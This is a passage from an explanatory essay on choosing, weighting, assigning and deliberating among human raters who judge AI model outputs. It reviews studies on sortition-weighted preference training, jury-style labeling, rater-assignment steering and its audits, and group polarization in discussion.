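- Type B: 0.50 / 0.30 ≈ 1.67

Each group now has a total weight of 50. If 60% of the A's and 30% of the B's flag an answer, the share who flag it is 51% without weights and 45% with them, so weighting flips the majority label.

The price is precision, because the result now depends more heavily on fewer people. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

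100² / (70 × 0.714² + 30 × 1.667²) ≈ 84

The weighted result is about as precise as one from 84 equally weighted raters, provided that ratings vary about as much in both groups. That is better than discarding 40 A's to get an even split, which would leave only 60 raters. Precision falls quickly in more lopsided pools. With 95 A's and 5 B's, the weights are 0.53 and 10, and the result is about as precise as one from 19 equally weighted raters. One careless B could then move the result by 10 percentage points. Weighting cannot make up for a pool with no B's.

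To match several attributes at once, survey researchers adjust the weights to fit one attribute at a time and repeat until all of them fit. Like quotas on single attributes, this can still leave combinations of attributes out of proportion.

Suppose the developer instead draws a panel of 10 A's and 10 B's by lottery from the 70/30 pool. Each A has a 1 in 7 chance of selection and each B a 1 in 3 chance. A B's chance is 2.33 times as high, which matches the ratio of the weights, 1.67 to 0.71. Weighting everyone in the pool by their chance of selection therefore gives the same answer as averaging all the panels the developer might have drawn, in this case 45%. A single panel of 20 would typically miss that average by about 9 points.

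### A lottery applied to a model's training data

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried both methods on the data that trains a language model. They used PRISM, one of the few public datasets that link ratings to detailed information about each rater. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, of whom 1,396 held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants also reported their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status and country, but not their politics. The pool is unusually varied but still has too many White, Western and educated people.

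Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to estimate how much worse off other people are when an unbalanced panel chooses a model. They let random groups of participants choose their favorite model, then checked how much everyone else liked it. In the US sample, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that the sample as a whole liked less than those chosen by representative panels of 100. Panels of 100 White participants did slightly better than representative panels on the overall average, but worse for participants who weren't White.

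Sana and colleagues set quotas to match US adults on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They allowed each quota to miss its target by 10% of its value. From a pool of almost 1,400 raters, the largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 people. They drew one such panel with LEXIMIN. Then they trained copies of the language model Llama with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. They compared five versions:

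- one trained only on the panel's 5,737 comparisons
- one trained on everyone's 57,750 comparisons, with each rater weighted by their chance of selection under LEXIMIN
- one trained on everyone's comparisons without weights
- one trained on 9,541 comparisons from 230 people in PRISM's own US sample
- the original model with no preference training

The panel and the weights are linked in the same way as in the 70/30 example. Let Lᵢ be the model's average error in predicting rater *i*'s choices, πᵢ the rater's chance of selection, and *k* the panel size. Training on a panel minimizes the average of Lᵢ over its members. Since rater *i* is on the panel with probability πᵢ, the average of this quantity over all possible draws is

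(1/*k*) × (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ),

and this is exactly what the weighted version minimizes. The identity applies to the training objective, not to the finished models. A model trained on one particular panel can behave quite differently from the weighted model.

Sana and colleagues judged the five versions against a "constitution" of 75 principles for AI behavior from an earlier project. About 1,000 US adults, recruited to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, had proposed and voted on the principles. The language model GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, and each version answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers in random order. The scores below are the average number of other versions that each version beat, so 4 is perfect and 2 is average. The columns give the model's size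 in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

| Training data | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 145 only | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The order is the same at every size, and at 8 billion parameters the panel version also comes first under five other ways of combining the rankings. In direct comparisons at that size, the panel version beat the unweighted version 61.8% of the time, and the weighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time.

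Across three models of increasing size, the weighted version's lead over the unweighted one grows from 0.04 to 0.05 to 0.08, but the panel version's lead rises from 0.49 to 0.56 and then falls to 0.53. These results only partly support Sana and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit of representative panels grows with model size. The largest model also comes from a different Llama release than the other two, so its results may reflect the release as well as its size.

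### Other explanations for the panel's lead

There is reason to doubt that a more representative panel brought the model closer to the public's values. The weighted version aims at the same demographic mix as the panel, yet at 8 billion parameters it gained only 0.08 over unweighted training, while the panel version gained 0.53. If the mix were the main cause, weighting should have captured most of the benefit. Even the 0.08 may not come entirely from demographics, because the weighted version also stopped people who made many comparisons from counting for more than people who made few.

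The amount of data is one alternative explanation. The panel version had the fewest comparisons and the highest score, the US version had the second fewest and the second highest, and the two versions with everyone's data had the most comparisons and the lowest scores. All four went through the same number of training steps, so the panel version was trained on each comparison about 20 times, and the versions with everyone's data twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the panel and US versions for fewer steps, so that training changed them no more than it changed the others, and the order of the scores stayed the same. But the panel version was still trained on each comparison about 12 times. The study has no model trained for just as long on 145 raters chosen without quotas, which would have helped to separate the effect of the mix from the effect of a small dataset.

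The result may also be due to chance, because the study drew only one panel. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's rankings, so they don't measure variation between panels. Kirk and colleagues found that the top ten models in PRISM often changed places when they sampled a different 100 people. A second panel of 145 could have produced a noticeably different model.

The panel was meant to represent Americans, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were from the United Kingdom. A British graduate could fill a seat meant for an American graduate, even though Saakyan and colleagues found that both cultural zone and demographics affect safety ratings. The panel still scored better than PRISM's actual US sample on an American measure, which is odd if representing Americans was what mattered. PRISM didn't record politics, so a panel could meet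 all seven quotas and still be almost entirely liberal.

Finally, no person checked any answer against the constitution. GPT-5.2's repeated rankings agreed well with one another, but the Americans who wrote the principles might have ranked the answers differently. All the versions started from a Llama model that had not been trained to hold a conversation, and GPT-5.2 may have ranked some of them higher for being more coherent.

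The study shows that a developer can run a lottery or apply selection weights within an ordinary training process. The weighted version's 52.0% win rate, a small gain, is the best estimate of the effect of balancing the raters.

### Choosing a jury after the ratings are in

A developer can also decide whose judgments should count after collecting the ratings. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Jury Learning*, a method for deciding whether an online comment is toxic. They trained a model to predict how each rater in a large dataset would score a new comment. The user then describes a 12-seat jury, for example six men and six women, evenly split among four ethnic groups. The system picks matching raters at random, predicts each one's score and averages the 12 predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median verdict.

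Jury Learning depends on predicting individual raters' scores well. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions missed a rater's actual score by 0.61 on average. A standard model that gives everyone the same prediction missed by 0.90, and a version given only each rater's groups missed by 0.81. About two-thirds of the improvement came from information about the individual, which fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that a rater's ID number improves predictions much more than demographics do. The standard model was least accurate for Black raters, with an average miss of 1.12, which Jury Learning reduced to 0.65.

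Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyze 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original dataset, and they changed 14% of the classifications. That figure compares the juries with the standard model, so it reflects both the juries' make-up and a different prediction method. It also isn't evidence that the new verdicts were better, since the moderators and the original raters may have had different standards. The system also searches for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which is more useful than the 14% figure to someone checking that verdict. If swapping one juror is enough, the developer knows that the outcome depends on a close choice about whom to seat.

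Newer systems predict jurors' ratings in other ways. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model with specialized parts that uses the rater's demographics to help decide which parts handle each rating. The paper compares it with Jury Learning and other methods on five datasets. Jury Learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the largest dataset, which contains toxicity ratings by about 17,000 people. Only 40% of the raters in that test also appeared in the training data, compared with at least 85% in the other four, and a method that relies on knowing individuals would likely struggle there. The new model did best on that dataset, but a fine-tuned Llama model did best on the DICES safety ratings. A developer should test any such system on its own data before letting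 predicted jurors decide anything.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) extends the idea from labeling comments to choosing a chatbot's answers. Each juror is a small reward model representing one person's preferences. The chatbot drafts several answers, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When public values change, the developer can add new jurors by collecting a few comparisons from each new person, without retraining the chatbot.

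Freedman tested this with invented jurors whose values loosely imitate those of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. On a question about gender equality, juries from the three centuries chose three different answers. When a jury had equal numbers from each century, counting first choices usually produced the sixteenth-century jurors' favorite, while counting points for each rank usually produced the twentieth-century jurors' favorite. The sixteenth-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the others did, so they probably split their first choices less. Because Freedman set the jurors' values by hand, the experiment can't show how often this would happen with real people. But it does show that the same mix can produce different outcomes under different voting rules, so the developer should choose the rule before seeing which answer wins.

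All these methods need real ratings from the kinds of people they seat. If the data contains only a few conservative Hispanic men, a developer might fill the remaining seats by telling a language model to answer as one. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 models. Describing a group to the model tended to move its ratings toward the real ratings of majority groups but away from those of minority groups, especially when the model judged offensiveness. Prompting is therefore least reliable for minority groups, whose seats are usually the ones left empty.

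### Requiring agreement across groups

A developer can also require groups to agree, rather than giving each a set share of the vote. On X, a Community Note appears under a post only if raters who have usually disagreed with each other in the past find it helpful, so one side can't get a note published just by having more raters. X infers raters' leanings from their ratings, so it doesn't need to ask which party they support.

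The rule needs a default for cases where the groups disagree, and that default can decide most of the outcomes. Suppose one rater flags an answer with probability 0.7 and a rater from another group independently flags it with probability 0.4. They both flag it 28% of the time, both pass it 18% of the time and disagree the other 54%. A developer that flags an answer only when both raters object will flag it 28% of the time, while one that passes it only when both approve will flag it 82% of the time. X has an easy default, which is not to show the note. A chatbot has to give the user some response, and even a refusal will displease one side.

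Content can win approval across political lines, as the AI-written notes in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* did, but training a model on agreement across groups is harder. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, studied methods such as DPO when different types of people want different things. They found a version that, given enough data, would learn the model that satisfies people most on average. But someone of each type must judge every comparison, and the method can use only the comparisons on which all the types agree. They also proved that no method of this kind can use the other comparisons and still be sure of learning that model.

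The waste grows with the number of groups. If each group's rater independently prefers the first of two answers with probability 0.6, raters from two groups agree 52% of the time, but raters from five groups all agree only 9% of the time. A developer would have to pay for about 11 sets of five ratings to get one usable set.

### When no set of weights is enough

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the limits of a single model with three equally common types of people who want summaries of different lengths. The numbers show how much each type values each length:

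| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Ordinary DPO training would favor medium summaries even though they have the lowest average value. Type C slightly prefers medium, and a comparison records which answer a person chose but not how much they cared. Under the usual model of how people choose, medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons against either alternative, so it ranks first. No number of anonymous comparisons is enough to recover the true averages. Developers should therefore record which comparisons came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that even two comparisons per person allow a partial correction.

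Better records would not resolve the conflict between A and B. If the developer ignores C and weights A and B equally, short and long summaries tie at an average of 2, and either choice gives one type 4 and the other 0. Shifting the weights slightly toward A makes the model write long summaries, and toward B short ones, so the weights only determine which type gets 0. A single model could serve both types well if they both valued medium summaries at 3.

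A single model therefore fails when groups want opposite answers to the same request, no compromise satisfies them, and the model can't tell who is asking. The last condition is often the easiest to change. A chatbot can ask how long a summary should be, or let users choose a setting. A developer can also train separate reward models for different types of people, which takes more compute and storage.

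Some questions need one answer for everyone, and Shirali and colleagues give shared standards of truth and safety as examples. If half the public wants chatbots to provide dosing schedules and the other half wants this banned, no mix of panel members will produce a rule that suits both. A fair panel can still make the decision more acceptable to the side that loses.

PRISM gives a rough idea of how well a single model can suit real users. In the US sample, the most popular of the 21 models was the top choice in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared, usually alongside three others. Choosing at random would give about 25%. Some of the other 55% is noise, and much of it may reflect differences between the questions people asked, so it doesn't measure irreconcilable values. But a developer with a perfectly balanced panel should still expect many users to prefer a different model.

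## Assigning raters to items

Even a balanced pool of raters can produce unbalanced panels. Developers rarely ask everyone in the pool to judge every item, because that would cost too much. The usual practice is three to five raters per item, as Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. With so few raters, a panel can easily come entirely from one group.

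### How often a random panel is one-sided

Suppose a developer draws each panel at random from a large pool, where a share *p* of raters belongs to group A and the rest to group B. A panel of *k* raters is all A with probability *p*ᵏ and all B with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of a one-sided panel is *p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For three raters from a 50/50 pool, that is 25%.

| Raters per panel | One-sided panels, 50/50 pool | One-sided panels, 70/30 pool |
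|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 37% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 17% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 13 | 0.02% | 1% |

With 1,000 items and three raters for each, the even pool would produce about 125 all-A panels and 125 all-B panels, while the 70/30 pool would produce about 343 all-A panels and only 27 all-B. One-sided panels are less likely in a small pool, because each A chosen leaves fewer A's for the remaining seats. With five A's and five B's, 17% of three-person panels are one-sided.

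The mix of raters assigned to an item matters only when the groups judge that item differently. In the earlier example of strict type A and lenient type B raters, an all-A panel flags the answer 78.4% of the time and an all-B panel 35.2%.

### Larger panels, quotas and averaging

Going from three raters to five cuts the share of one-sided panels from 25% to 6.25% in an even pool, but it costs two-thirds more. In a 70/30 pool, getting the share down to 1% takes 13 raters, which few projects can afford for every item. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a dataset of quality ratings for AI-generated images and videos, cost about $150,000. The paper considers the International Telecommunication Union's suggestion of 15 raters per item impractical. The dataset averages at least three raters for each training item and 12 for each test item. This seems a sensible split, since a bad test label can distort every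 later comparison between models, while training averages over many labels.

A quota within each panel needs no extra ratings. Three seats can't be split evenly between groups A and B, but a developer can alternate between AAB and ABB panels. This reduces the largest possible gap between two panels judging the example answer from 43 points to 16. The overall flag rate hardly changes (57.7%, compared with 57.5% for random panels), so quotas within panels mainly improve individual labels.

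Quotas make scheduling harder. If B's make up a tenth of the pool and every three-person panel needs one, each B has to do 4.5 times as much work as each A. Small panels can also meet very few quotas at once, so a panel with both men and women can still have three members from the same party.

When a developer needs only an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that raters flag, averaging over many items reduces the effect of panel make-up without extra work. If every answer were like the one in the example, the mix of raters on a random three-person panel would typically move an answer's chance of being flagged about 13 percentage points from the average. Over 1,000 answers, each with its own randomly drawn panel, these deviations would mostly cancel, and the overall rate would be off by about 0.4 points. Averaging doesn't correct individual labels, so it doesn't help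 when each label is used to make a decision, such as whether a post stays up.

The deviations also cancel less well if the same raters judge a whole batch. With batches of 20, the 1,000 answers involve only 50 draws, and the typical error rises to 1.8 points. Pandita and colleagues used a dataset of social media comments, judged in batches of 20, to simulate how many ratings a developer would need to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. Allowing for the batches raised the number two- to fivefold, depending on the scoring method. These multiples are rough because the simulation tested only a few numbers of ratings, with large gaps between them.

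Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether to use a fixed budget for more items or more raters per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading ratings across items also did better in all 15 budget comparisons. Extra ratings on the same item still helped, but the second extra rating improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. By contrast, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *Forest vs Tree* that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough for a reliable comparison, but almost always with more than 10 raters per item.

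The findings conflict largely because the researchers measured different things. In *Forest vs Tree*, extra raters per item helped most with measures that depend on the full spread of responses. A developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots people prefer should therefore usually have more items rated, while one who wants to know how a community divides over each answer needs more raters per answer.

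### Steering a model with honest ratings

So far, raters have been assigned to items at random. Liu and colleagues studied what happens when a person or system, which they call the collector, chooses the assignments to push the result in one direction. In their experiments, the collector can't change anyone's answers, the number of items each person judges, or the number of raters per item. On the chatbot data, it also can't change how many raters from each demographic group are on each panel.

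These limits don't prevent a swap like the one between Alice and Bob, which raised the expected number of flags from 0.6 to 1.6. The swap works because each is strict about a different topic. If Alice flagged everything with probability 0.8 and Bob flagged everything with probability 0.3, the expected number would be 1.1 with or without the swap. Fixed workloads stop a collector from giving strict raters more items, but not from assigning raters to the topics they are strict about.

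Liu and colleagues used existing datasets in which each person had already rated many items, so they could look up how anyone they assigned had actually judged an item. The experiment had four steps:

1. The collector uses each person's past judgments to predict how they would judge each new item.
2. Among all the assignments that keep the required counts, the collector picks the one with the highest predicted total of unsafe judgments. To push the other way, it picks the lowest.
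3. The assigned people's real judgments train a model to score new items. The model never learns who rated what.
4. Liu and colleagues compare this model with others trained on blind assignments, which keep the same counts but ignore everyone's judgments.

The experiment used DICES, a collection of chatbot safety ratings, and tested four designs with three raters per conversation. The last column shows how much steering upward raised the share of new conversations that the trained model flagged as unsafe, compared with the average for six blind assignments.

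| Raters | Training conversations | Change in flag rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | 104 (first split) | +63.1 points (48.5 to 76.7) |
| 104 | 104 (second split) | +5.0 points (0.05 to 12.7) |
| 144 | 144 | +8.9 points (5.0 to 13.1) |
| 144 | 432 | +6.1 points (−2.6 to 14.1) |

The last interval includes zero, and so does the interval for the second split under another standard calculation. The evidence is therefore strong in two designs and suggestive in the other two.

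The 63-point shift is also less typical than it looks. Steering raised the share of unsafe judgments in the training data from about 35% to 44% in the first split and from 31% to 38% in the second. These similar changes moved the trained model's flag rate by 63 points in the first split but only 5 in the second, probably because the model flags a conversation only if its score passes a cutoff, and many scores in the first split were close to that cutoff. A second language model showed the same contrast, with shifts of 37 and 2.4 points.

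A data collector could raise or lower hazard scores for driving videos by choosing which raters scored which clips. Forty-eight people had rated how hazardous short clips looked, and Liu and colleagues assigned each person 18 clips and each clip three raters. Assignments meant to raise scores increased the trained model's scores by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and assignments meant to lower them reduced the model's scores by 3.5 points. The share of clips that the model rated above 50 rose by 12.5 percentage points in the first case and fell by 9.5 in the second.

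Larger panels protect better against chance in assigning raters than against deliberate steering by a collector who knows them. Doubling the panels to six raters only reduced the gap between the upward and downward models from 7.0 points to 6.3, but disagreement between models trained on different blind assignments fell from 7.5% of clips to 3.9%.

The collector in these experiments had detailed records on the raters. In the first DICES split, it had 100 past judgments from each person and assigned only three new ones. When Liu and colleagues let it link only 10 of the 100 to the person who made them, the steered model's flag rate fell by 49 points. On the road videos, they also shuffled each person's past reactions among the clips, keeping that person's overall strictness the same. The gap between the models steered upward and downward disappeared, which confirms that steering depends on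 knowing what each rater is strict about.

### Results that depend on the comparison

The size of the measured effect depends heavily on the blind assignments used as the reference. In the design with 432 conversations, Liu and colleagues first compared steering upward with two blind assignments and found that it lowered the flag rate by 5.5 points. Compared with six new blind assignments, it raised the rate by 6.1 points. Nearly all of this 11.6-point swing came from changing the reference, since rerunning the steered model changed its flag rate by only 0.1 points. Models trained on the six blind assignments disagreed with one another on 13.3% of decisions in this design, compared with 0.2% in the second split of 104 conversations.

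Chance alone produced an even larger difference in the first split. Liu and colleagues trained one model on each of two blind assignments with the same people, workloads and gender quotas. One model flagged none of the new conversations, and the other flagged 31%. A developer who collects three ratings per item and trains one model could get either result, even if no one manipulated the assignment. An auditor needs to know how much results vary among many blind assignments before blaming a collector for an odd one.

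### Fixing part of the assignment in advance

The most direct safeguard is to assign raters to items by a rule that ignores judgments, such as a lottery. Assigning every pairing by lottery is often impractical because people work different hours, speak different languages and have different skills. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a compromise on the road videos, in which a blind rule fixed half of the 864 rater-clip pairings and the collector filled in the rest.

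With the same number of ratings, the gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and with a different image model from 9.0 to 3.5. Both reductions are about 61%, although the rule fixed only half the pairings. Each fixed pairing also takes a place on a panel and part of a rater's workload, so it blocks other pairings the collector would have wanted.

Nobody has shown that this works as well for chatbot safety. For DICES, Liu and colleagues only calculated the most that a collector who knew every answer in advance could move the share of unsafe judgments. In the first split, that was 99.7 points, so the collector could have gotten almost any result from honest raters. Fixing half the pairings cut it to 49.8 points. But they trained no models on these assignments, so the effect on a model's decisions is unknown. Even a complete lottery can also produce the 0% model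 or the 31% model by chance.

Another possible safeguard is a content quota, which fixes how many items of each kind a person judges. If Alice and Bob must each judge an answer on their original topic, the swap is impossible. Liu and colleagues sorted the road clips into four groups by visual similarity and required each person to judge a set number from each. The gap was 5.0 points, compared with 6.5 to 7.4 when the groups mixed unrelated clips. On DICES, content quotas didn't help. In the second split, flag rates differed between the upward and downward models by 36 points with content quotas, but by only 9 and 16 points with quotas based on mixed groups. A content quota works only if its categories match the topics on which raters disagree, and a developer may not know those topics in advance.

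Correcting the model's scores afterward works less well. On the road videos, Liu and colleagues shifted each model's scores to match ratings from a separate set of clips. This nearly eliminated the average difference from the blind models, but the share of clips that the steered models rated highly hazardous was still 5.6 percentage points higher or 3.8 points lower. In the DICES design with 144 conversations, a similar correction cut the difference in flag rates to 0.1 points, but the corrected model missed 99% of the conversations that most raters considered unsafe.

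### Skew that nobody intended

Ordinary scheduling can also unbalance panels, as it does in some appeals courts. Suppose half of a pool lives in India and half in the United States, and raters take items from a shared queue. If the developer releases a set of items in the Indian morning, 90% of the available raters might be in India. Then 73% of three-person panels would come entirely from one country, compared with 25% if raters from both countries were equally available. If the developer releases another set in the American morning, the two countries' total workloads could still come out equal, and the developer's summary would show perfect balance even though Indians had judged most of one set and Americans most of the other.

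Hiring in waves can have the same effect. For *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), a comparison of human and AI tutors, researchers hired 21 raters, then added seven men and seven people aged 50 or older to improve the balance. This gave them 35 raters, five for each of seven batches. Spreading the new recruits evenly would put at least one man and one person aged 50 or older on every batch. Filling the batches in order of hiring would make the last batch's raters all 50 or older, even though the overall demographics would be the same.

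Letting raters choose their own tasks also skews the ratings. People who find slurs upsetting may skip hateful posts and leave them to people who mind less. The posts would then get milder ratings than the full pool would give. A demographic quota won't fix this if those who skip and those who stay belong to the same groups. Developers should at least record who declined each item and check whether those people judge similar items more strictly.

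Routing by expertise is different because the developer intends it, usually for a good reason, such as not having programmers grade legal writing. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, used a separate expert panel for each type of task and a panel of crowd workers for some subjective criteria. But if the legal panel is stricter than the programming panel, a model that is equally good at both will look worse at law. Within each field, a developer can still choose raters at random from those who are qualified. For criteria that need no special knowledge, such as clarity, having the panels rate a few of the same items would show whether one is stricter than another.

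### Auditing who rated what

An auditor can test for deliberate or accidental skew by comparing the real assignment with simulated ones. The auditor should draw, for example, 1,000 random assignments with the same workloads, panel sizes and quotas, then use raters' past judgments to predict how many unsafe flags the panels would produce under each of these and under the real assignment. If the real assignment's total is higher than 990 of the 1,000 simulated totals, chance is unlikely to explain it. The auditor should repeat the test for each topic and period, since a skew toward strictness on one topic can offset a skew toward leniency on another.

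The test can't show intent, since a shared queue could send health questions to strict raters just because of when those raters are awake. To tell deliberate assignment from coincidence, the auditor needs to know who could see past judgments when the assignments were made, and whether anyone changed the assignments by hand. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record the assignment rule and access to information.

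Published research seldom makes such a check easy. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025 described 2,667 rating tasks. The papers explained how raters were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but described raters' training for only 18.7%. The study's list of details that every paper should report includes the number of raters per item, but not the rule that matched raters to items. Many datasets also lack lasting rater IDs, as Pandita and colleagues point out, and without them an outsider can't reconstruct who judged what.

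A developer can make the audit possible at little cost:

- Write down the assignment rule and its random seed (the number that lets others repeat the draw) before collection starts.
- Keep individual rating histories away from whoever makes the assignments, unless the rule needs them.
- Draw a new panel for each item where possible, or use small batches.
- Release different kinds of items in a random order across the day.
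- Log every refusal, replacement and manual change, along with an anonymous rater ID and the time of each rating.

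## Deciding whether members should discuss before they judge

After assigning three raters to an answer, a developer can collect their scores separately or let them talk first. In a discussion, one rater can point out a danger the others missed, but the others can also pressure her until she gives in. Which happens more often depends on who is in the group, what they have to decide and how the developer runs the discussion.

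### How like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarization moves members of a group further in the direction they already leaned, and is one possible reason for the voting pattern on one-party panels of judges. Sunstein (2000) notes in *Deliberative Trouble?* that researchers measure how extreme a view is on whatever scale they give the group, so a more extreme view isn't necessarily wrong.

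Polarization is different from convergence, which often accompanies it. Suppose five raters score an answer's harm from 0 to 10, discuss it, and score it again in private:

| | Scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 1.4 |
| After, if they only converge | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 0.6 |
| After, if they also polarize | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 0.6 |

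A developer who averages the scores gets 7 whether or not they converge. Polarization moves the average to 8, which would change the label if the cutoff were 7.5. A group's joint verdict can also move further than its members' private views. The five might sign a verdict of 8 while their private scores still average 7.

Sunstein describes two main causes. The first is an imbalance in the arguments members hear. If four of the five raters lean toward "harmful", most of the reasons they mention will support "harmful", and each rater will hear some that are new to her. The second is social comparison. People care about how they look to the group and to themselves, so a rater who thought of herself as strict may raise her score when she finds the others are just as strict. A third explanation is that agreement makes people more confident. Someone who is unsure picks a moderate score, then gives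 a more extreme one after learning that others think the same.

Bringing in outside arguments helps with the first of these causes, and private scoring helps with the second. Misplaced confidence is harder to prevent because agreement is sometimes good evidence. According to Sunstein, groups shift more when their members start out extreme, share an identity such as a party or profession, or meet regularly without hearing other views. A permanent team of safety specialists could easily meet all three conditions.

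### Two Colorado cities and 500 mock juries

Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested polarization on 63 Colorado citizens. Some came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the rest from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups tried to reach a joint position on each issue, and members also gave their own views anonymously before and after the discussion.

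The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Members of each group moved closer to one another, and the gap between the two cities widened. The opposite shifts are the most convincing part of the result, because a general effect of discussion, such as greater caution, would have moved both cities in the same direction.

The experiment was small, however. Its 63 participants made only about ten groups of six, and because members of a group influence one another, each group counts as one independent observation. No group mixed people from different cities, so the experiment can't show how much that would have helped.

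A much larger experiment suggests that mixing isn't always enough. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. Jurors judged individually how severely to punish a defendant, then deliberated. When they used a rating scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as group polarization predicts. Juries' dollar awards were typically higher than the amount their median member had chosen beforehand.

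The study attributes the higher awards to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a larger award persuade people more than arguments for a smaller one. This asymmetry can move a politically mixed group as easily as a like-minded one. Deliberation also made the dollar awards more erratic, although one might have expected six people to be more consistent than one.

Raters who discuss chatbot safety could face a similar asymmetry, since it may be easier to argue that someone might get hurt than that nearly everyone will be fine. This is a conjecture, but a developer can test it by checking whether discussion moves most scores in the same direction. A scale with fixed ends and a description of each point also seems safer than an open-ended one.

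### Deliberative Polls

The best evidence that discussion need not polarize people comes from Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised. Organizers recruit a random sample of the public and assign them at random to small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing papers in advance, hold moderated discussions and question experts. They report their views in anonymous questionnaires before and after.

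In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues analyzed 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. They treated each group's views on each issue as one case, which gave 2,601 cases, and put all views on a scale from 0 to 1.

- **Polarization:** The group's average moved toward the nearer extreme in 45% of cases. Overall, averages moved 0.022 toward the middle.
- **Convergence:** Members' views grew more alike in 60% of cases, but the standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on average.
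- **Deference to the advantaged:** Groups moved toward the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members in slightly less than half of cases, whichever advantage the researchers tested.

The average participant moved by 0.2, a fifth of the scale, but these changes of mind didn't consistently push groups toward an extreme.

The results call for some caution because Fishkin co-wrote the study and random errors in the first questionnaire would make moderation look more common. A group that scored unusually high by chance will tend to score lower the second time. More importantly, these groups were mixed by design, and many had no strong leaning to amplify, so the polls don't contradict the Colorado experiment. They do show that ordinary people can discuss contested issues at length without routinely polarizing.

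Sunstein had already noted that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarize, and he attributed this to the materials they receive. Luskin and colleagues emphasize three other features. Participants don't have to reach a joint decision, organizers discourage them from announcing which policy they favor or voting along the way, and random assignment makes each group varied. But Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have seldom tested such features separately.

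### Questions with a checkable answer

Like-minded groups can even become more accurate when they discuss facts. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) describes an experiment by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola, in which all-Democratic and all-Republican groups answered politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. Participants gave an estimate, saw the average answer from the rest of their group, and could then revise their own. According to the news site Inverse, 2,240 people took part.

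After the exchange, individual beliefs were 35% more accurate. Democrats and Republicans also moved closer together, although neither had seen the other party's answers. One possible reason is that people with better information stick to their estimates while the others adjust, which moves the group toward the truth.

The 35% figure doesn't measure how much a panel's average would improve. Suppose the right answer is 9 and two people guess 4 and 12. If both move to their average of 8, their average error falls from 4 to 1, but a developer could have got 8 by averaging the original guesses. Some of the individual gain may come from this kind of averaging.

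This was also a narrow form of discussion. Participants exchanged numbers without arguing, so they couldn't be swayed by hearing more arguments for one side, and Becker notes that they were motivated to be accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* cites other studies in which exchanging estimates improved them and some in which it led to herding, where people follow one another instead of their own information.

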